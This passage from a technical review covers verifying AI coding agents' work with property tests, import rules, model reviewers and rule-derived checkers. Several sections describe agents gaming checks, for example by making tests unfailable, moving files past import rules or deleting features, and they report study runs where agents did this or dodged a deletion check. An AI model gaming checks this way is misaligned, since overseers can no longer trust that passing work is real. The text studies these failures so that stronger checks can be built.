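Hypothesis generates sequences of postings and imports until the assertion fails, then searches for the simplest failing case, which here is a single import of 1. Such tests suit invariants that must hold after any sequence of operations. They can't check a rule about which function may make a change unless the change has an observable effect.

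An agent could make the test pass by removing `import_deposit` from the list of operations. It could also call Hypothesis's `assume()` to discard every case where the two numbers differ, which would leave a test that can't fail.

If an agent writes the properties itself, it matters where it gets them. Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Spec-Driven PBT* that code that consistently implements a wrong rule will pass every test derived from that code. They had Claude Opus 5 look for bugs in 25 applications that agents had built from requirements documents. In one version of the method, Claude wrote properties from the requirements before opening the code, and in the other it worked from the code alone.

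| | From requirements first | From code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Bugs that only this method found | 56 | 43 |

Together, the two methods found 169 different bugs, but both found only 70 of them. Of the bugs that only the requirements-first method found, 61% involved wrong calculations or faulty changes of state, as in the ledger. Nearly half of those that only the code-based method found involved malformed or extreme inputs. The counts are approximate because Claude Opus 5 also judged which failures were real bugs, and the two methods' prompts differed in other ways.

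In a second experiment on established Python libraries, the bugs found by the two methods overlapped by 84%. Both methods had the libraries' documentation, which mostly describes individual functions. For the bank, a requirement such as "customers can spend money once we have imported it" would lead to a test that exposes the job's bug. An agent that read only the job's code might conclude that an import is supposed to leave the balance unchanged.

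### Import rules in continuous integration

Teams can write rules about a program's structure with tools such as ArchUnit, then check each change against them in continuous integration, which builds and tests changes automatically. Architects call automated checks that protect a design "fitness functions", a term that *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) traces to Ford and colleagues.

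The bank could forbid code in `jobs/` from importing the ledger's storage module. This kind of rule limits which parts of a program may depend on which others. It is easy to check, but it doesn't constrain values. It would also miss the original bug, because the job receives an account from elsewhere and can append to its entries without importing anything forbidden. Searching the code for direct changes to `entries` would be a better check.

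An agent could pass an import rule while defeating its purpose by moving the import job into the ledger's own folder, where the rule allows the import. It could also copy the storage code into the job, or load the module by name while the program runs, which a scan of import statements may not detect.

### Models as reviewers

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) recommends dependency rules and contract tests first, and model reviewers for design intent nobody has yet turned into an enforceable rule. A model reviewer can apply almost any rule someone can write in a sentence, but is the least reliable of these checks.

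Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, tested models on 980 decision records from 109 open-source projects. For each decision, the main model, Marco-o1, received the five pieces of code that a search ranked as most similar. It had to answer whether the code complied, or say that code alone could not settle the question. Three other models then reviewed its answer.

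On 305 decisions that the researchers also judged by hand, Marco-o1 was right 91% of the time. It identified 88% of the violations, but only 69% of the cases that could not be settled from code. The other models were right 83% to 90% of the time, but they had seen Marco-o1's answer, so their agreement with it is only weak evidence that it was right. Under the instructions, a decision also counted as violated if there was no trace of it in any of the five pieces of code, so a poor search could produce a false violation.

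The models did well on explicit decisions that were visible in the code. Of the 92 cases that at least one model misjudged, 42% concerned deployment and infrastructure and 26% concerned broad principles. These are shares of the errors, so they partly reflect how common each kind of decision was. In the bank example, a model could check the explicit decision that "only `post_entry()` may change an account's entries", but it might accept change (b) as consistent with the principle that "the ledger is the authority on customers' money".

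All four models were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, so current models would probably score higher, but they would still lack information that isn't in the code. An agent could also satisfy a model reviewer with code that only looks careful. For example, a model judge praised a program for discarding errors, which it called defensive.

### Repairs guided by a checker

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) measured how much better agents repair rule violations when a checker gives them the location of each one. The checker was CodeAssure, a commercial product of the company Wynter is affiliated with.

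The experiment used 30 pull requests, each adding a small feature to a copy of one of ten open-source projects. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 of them and left five correct. Three of the 25 had a defect visible from the code alone, such as a renamed function that some callers still called by its old name. Eight broke a project convention, and nine broke an architectural rule or a requirement such as including a test with every new command. The other five combined two or three defects.

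Claude Code worked on each pull request five times per condition with each of three models. In the first condition, it had to review the change against the project's conventions and structure and fix any problems. In the second, it had to fix the checker's findings. Each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but no patch. If any findings remained, the agent could make a second attempt.

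The agents had no compiler and couldn't run tests. Wynter built the repaired code afterwards and counted a repair as sound only if the defect was gone, the code compiled and the feature was still there. Each percentage below is a share of 125 runs:

| Model | Sound repairs, alone | Sound repairs, with checker | Feature removed, alone | Feature removed, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 runs | 7 runs |
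| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 runs | 2 runs |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 runs | 0 runs |

Working alone, the models repaired the code-visible defects in 14 or 15 of 15 runs, but they repaired violations of architectural rules in only 5 to 19 of 45. With the checker, the range for architectural rules was 35 to 45. (These counts by type of defect don't require the code to compile.)

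Fable, the largest model, removed the feature in more than a third of its runs without the checker, usually by deleting the new file that contained the defect. This satisfied the instruction to fix any problems that the pull request introduced, but it discarded the work. In the ledger, this would be like deleting the import job, after which no code would bypass `post_entry()` but customers' deposits would stop arriving. If runs were scored only on whether the defect was gone, Fable would have scored 80% and Sonnet 72%, although Sonnet made a slightly larger number of sound repairs.

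CodeAssure includes a deletion check, which reports a finding if the agent removes a file that the pull request added. Wynter repeated the experiment with this check turned off:

| Model | Feature removed, check on | Feature removed, check off | Sound repairs, check on | Sound repairs, check off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 runs | 19 runs | 69% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 runs | 29 runs | 90% | 70% |
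| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 runs | 17 runs | 93% | 85% |

Without the deletion check, Haiku removed features more often than it had alone, and Sonnet almost as often. Fable's drop in sound repairs could be due to chance (p = 0.25). With the check on, Fable kept and rewrote files it would otherwise have deleted, but nine of the rewrites did not compile.

In 21 Python repairs across the whole study, agents also got past the deletion check by deleting a validation routine but keeping its file. This removed a forbidden import along with the behaviour that the pull request was meant to add.

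An incomplete report from a checker can make a capable agent do worse than it would with no checker. One pull request broke four calls to a function, and the checker reported only one of them. Haiku fixed only that call in four of five runs, though it had repaired all four every time without the checker. Sonnet and Fable avoided the problem by changing the function so that the old calls worked again.

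The checker did better on the five correct pull requests. When Wynter asked agents to review these changes without the checker, they edited the code unnecessarily in 64% to 100% of runs, and Fable deleted the feature in the remaining 20% of its runs. With the checker, which reported no problems, the agents edited nothing. Part of this difference comes from the instructions, since an agent told to fix a list of findings has nothing to do if the list is empty.

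CodeAssure had each project's rules, including the types of rule that Wynter planted, and it detected all 31 defects at least in part. Nine free analysis tools without those rules together detected eight. Reviews from GitHub Copilot, which also had no custom rules, made no measurable difference to the repair rate. The study therefore mainly shows that it helps to know a project's rules, which someone must state first. Wynter's team also wrote the defects and the scoring program, though Wynter published the outcome of every run.

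The gains are much larger than in SWE-Shield, where giving agents the design constraints removed at most about a sixth of the violations. Two differences probably explain this. SWE-Shield's agents had to work out for themselves whether and where their patches broke a constraint, while CodeAssure reported the exact location of each violation. Wynter's defects were also small and had clear fixes, unlike many objections in real code reviews.

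Sonnet with the checker cost $0.17 per change, compared with $0.91 for Fable alone. The $0.17 includes the checker's usage but not its licence.

### Turning instruction files into checks

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, built a system that generates checks from a project's instruction file. It splits the file into single rules, keeps the headings above each one so that "use pytest" under "Backend" stays a backend rule, and sorts the rules into four groups:

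- Rules about commands become small programs that intercept a forbidden command before it runs.
- Rules about code style become searches of the code's structure.
- Rules about dependencies become checks on a graph of the project's imports.
- Rules that depend on the purpose of the code go to a model, which can only issue a warning.

The last group includes a rule from VS Code that one component must not use another's storage keys. The ledger rule could go in the second group, written as a search for direct changes to `entries`.

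Sharma generated instruction files for the 12 projects in SWE-bench Lite from their existing documentation and settings. ContextCov turned those instruction files into 788 checks. GPT-5.2 then attempted the 300 tasks in three ways: with the instruction file alone, with a second model criticising its patches, and with feedback from the checks.

| Feedback | Patches with no violations, by the checks | Patches with no faults, by the critic | Tasks solved |
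|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 29.2% | 53.0% |
| Model critic | 50.3% | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| ContextCov | 88.3% | 30.1% | 57.3% |

The rise from 67.0% to 88.3% shows that agents can satisfy specific checks when they receive the results. It is weaker evidence that they followed the rules better, because the same checks provided both the feedback and the score. The critic's assessments of ContextCov's patches and of those written without feedback were almost the same. Agents also solved more tasks with ContextCov, which is better evidence that the checks did no harm, and that gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031).

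Sharma also concludes that the critic made compliance worse, but that result is doubtful. The critic's two scores are identical in both the number of patches (151 of 300) and the average number of faults (1.01). Two different measures would rarely match like this, so one set of results may appear in both columns by mistake.

### False alarms and checks that run too late

Sharma tested the accuracy of ContextCov's checks by running them on the projects' existing code. The checks reported 5,435 violations, and human reviewers confirmed 83% of a sample. At that rate, more than 900 of the reports would be false alarms. Some false alarms result from a deliberate choice to interpret vague rules strictly. For example, if a file contains "use pnpm", ContextCov blocks three other JavaScript package managers everywhere, even if the author meant only one folder.

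Sharma argues that this strictness is worth the false alarms, since a developer can correct them by making the rule clearer, whereas a missed violation stays in the code. The argument is weaker when an agent works overnight with nobody to ask, because the agent may write a convoluted workaround to satisfy a mistaken check unless it can stop and report the conflict.

Slow feedback also causes problems. In *shitty types*, a programmer reports that adding type checks to an agent's loop made its results worse. The agent ran the checks only after it had working code, then used up much of its context fixing type errors. Checking after every edit used even more context.

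### Rules that the code already breaks

A team that turns on a new rule may find that existing code breaks it in many places, as in the Go project with 107 forbidden imports. If every violation blocks merging, nobody can merge a change until all of them are fixed. Teams therefore record the existing violations as a baseline and block only new ones.

*Architectural Debt Enforcement under Incomplete Observation* (Zhang, 2026) compares three kinds of baseline. A limit on the total number of violations misses a swap, where a developer or an agent removes one forbidden import and adds another. A fixed list of permitted violations catches the swap but lets an old violation return after someone has repaired it. A shrinking list, which drops each violation once it is gone, catches both problems. ArchUnit and dependency-cruiser, a similar tool for JavaScript, already support shrinking lists. In 480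 constructed scenarios, the shrinking list gave the right answer every time, the fixed list 420 times and the limit on the total 360 times. The scenarios repeated eight kinds of change, so the scores illustrate the logic but don't estimate how often each baseline would fail in practice.

All three depend on the scanner finding every import. Zhang tested this on 240 files from four JavaScript and TypeScript projects. For 74 of the files, 47 of them in one project, Fastify, the reference method could not establish the complete set of imports. An empty list of violations can therefore mean either that the code is clean or that the scanner couldn't read part of it. Zhang's design does not pass a change when the scanner couldn't read part of the code.

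### Checks that preserve an outdated design

Every check also protects the design its author had in mind. Suppose the bank decides to delete the stored balance and calculate it from the entries. A trigger that updates the stored number or a rule about which function may assign to `balance` would obstruct this change. An agent told to keep every check passing might leave the old field in place, leaving the bank with two versions of the balance again. The property-based test would still work after the redesign, because it only compares what `account.balance` returns with the sum of the entries. Checks on externally visible behaviour are therefore less likely to block a legitimate change than checks on implementation.

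Sharma notes that when a check blocks an agent, either the action is wrong or the rule needs updating, and suggests that the agent could propose the update. But if the agent can also approve the update, changing the rule becomes the easiest way to pass. Wynter made the rule files read-only for this or a similar reason, and Zhang's design assumes that an agent can't authorise its own exceptions. A model reviewer that reads every old record could also enforce rules that the team has abandoned. Su and colleagues left out decisions that projects had marked as superseded.

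### Findings that nobody fixes

Many teams have no such checks, or ignore them. Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of 395 developers in which architecture documents were mostly incomplete and outdated, and teams seldom checked code against them. Architects in three industrial projects also described kinds of rules that common tools don't cover. Teams that use the tools rarely fix the violations, but checks in continuous integration work better because developers can fix violations before each release.

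Agents could reduce the labour of fixing violations. In Wynter's experiment, they repaired most of the violations the checker reported, for less than two dollars per change on average. Those violations were in small, new features, however, and other code may depend on an old violation.
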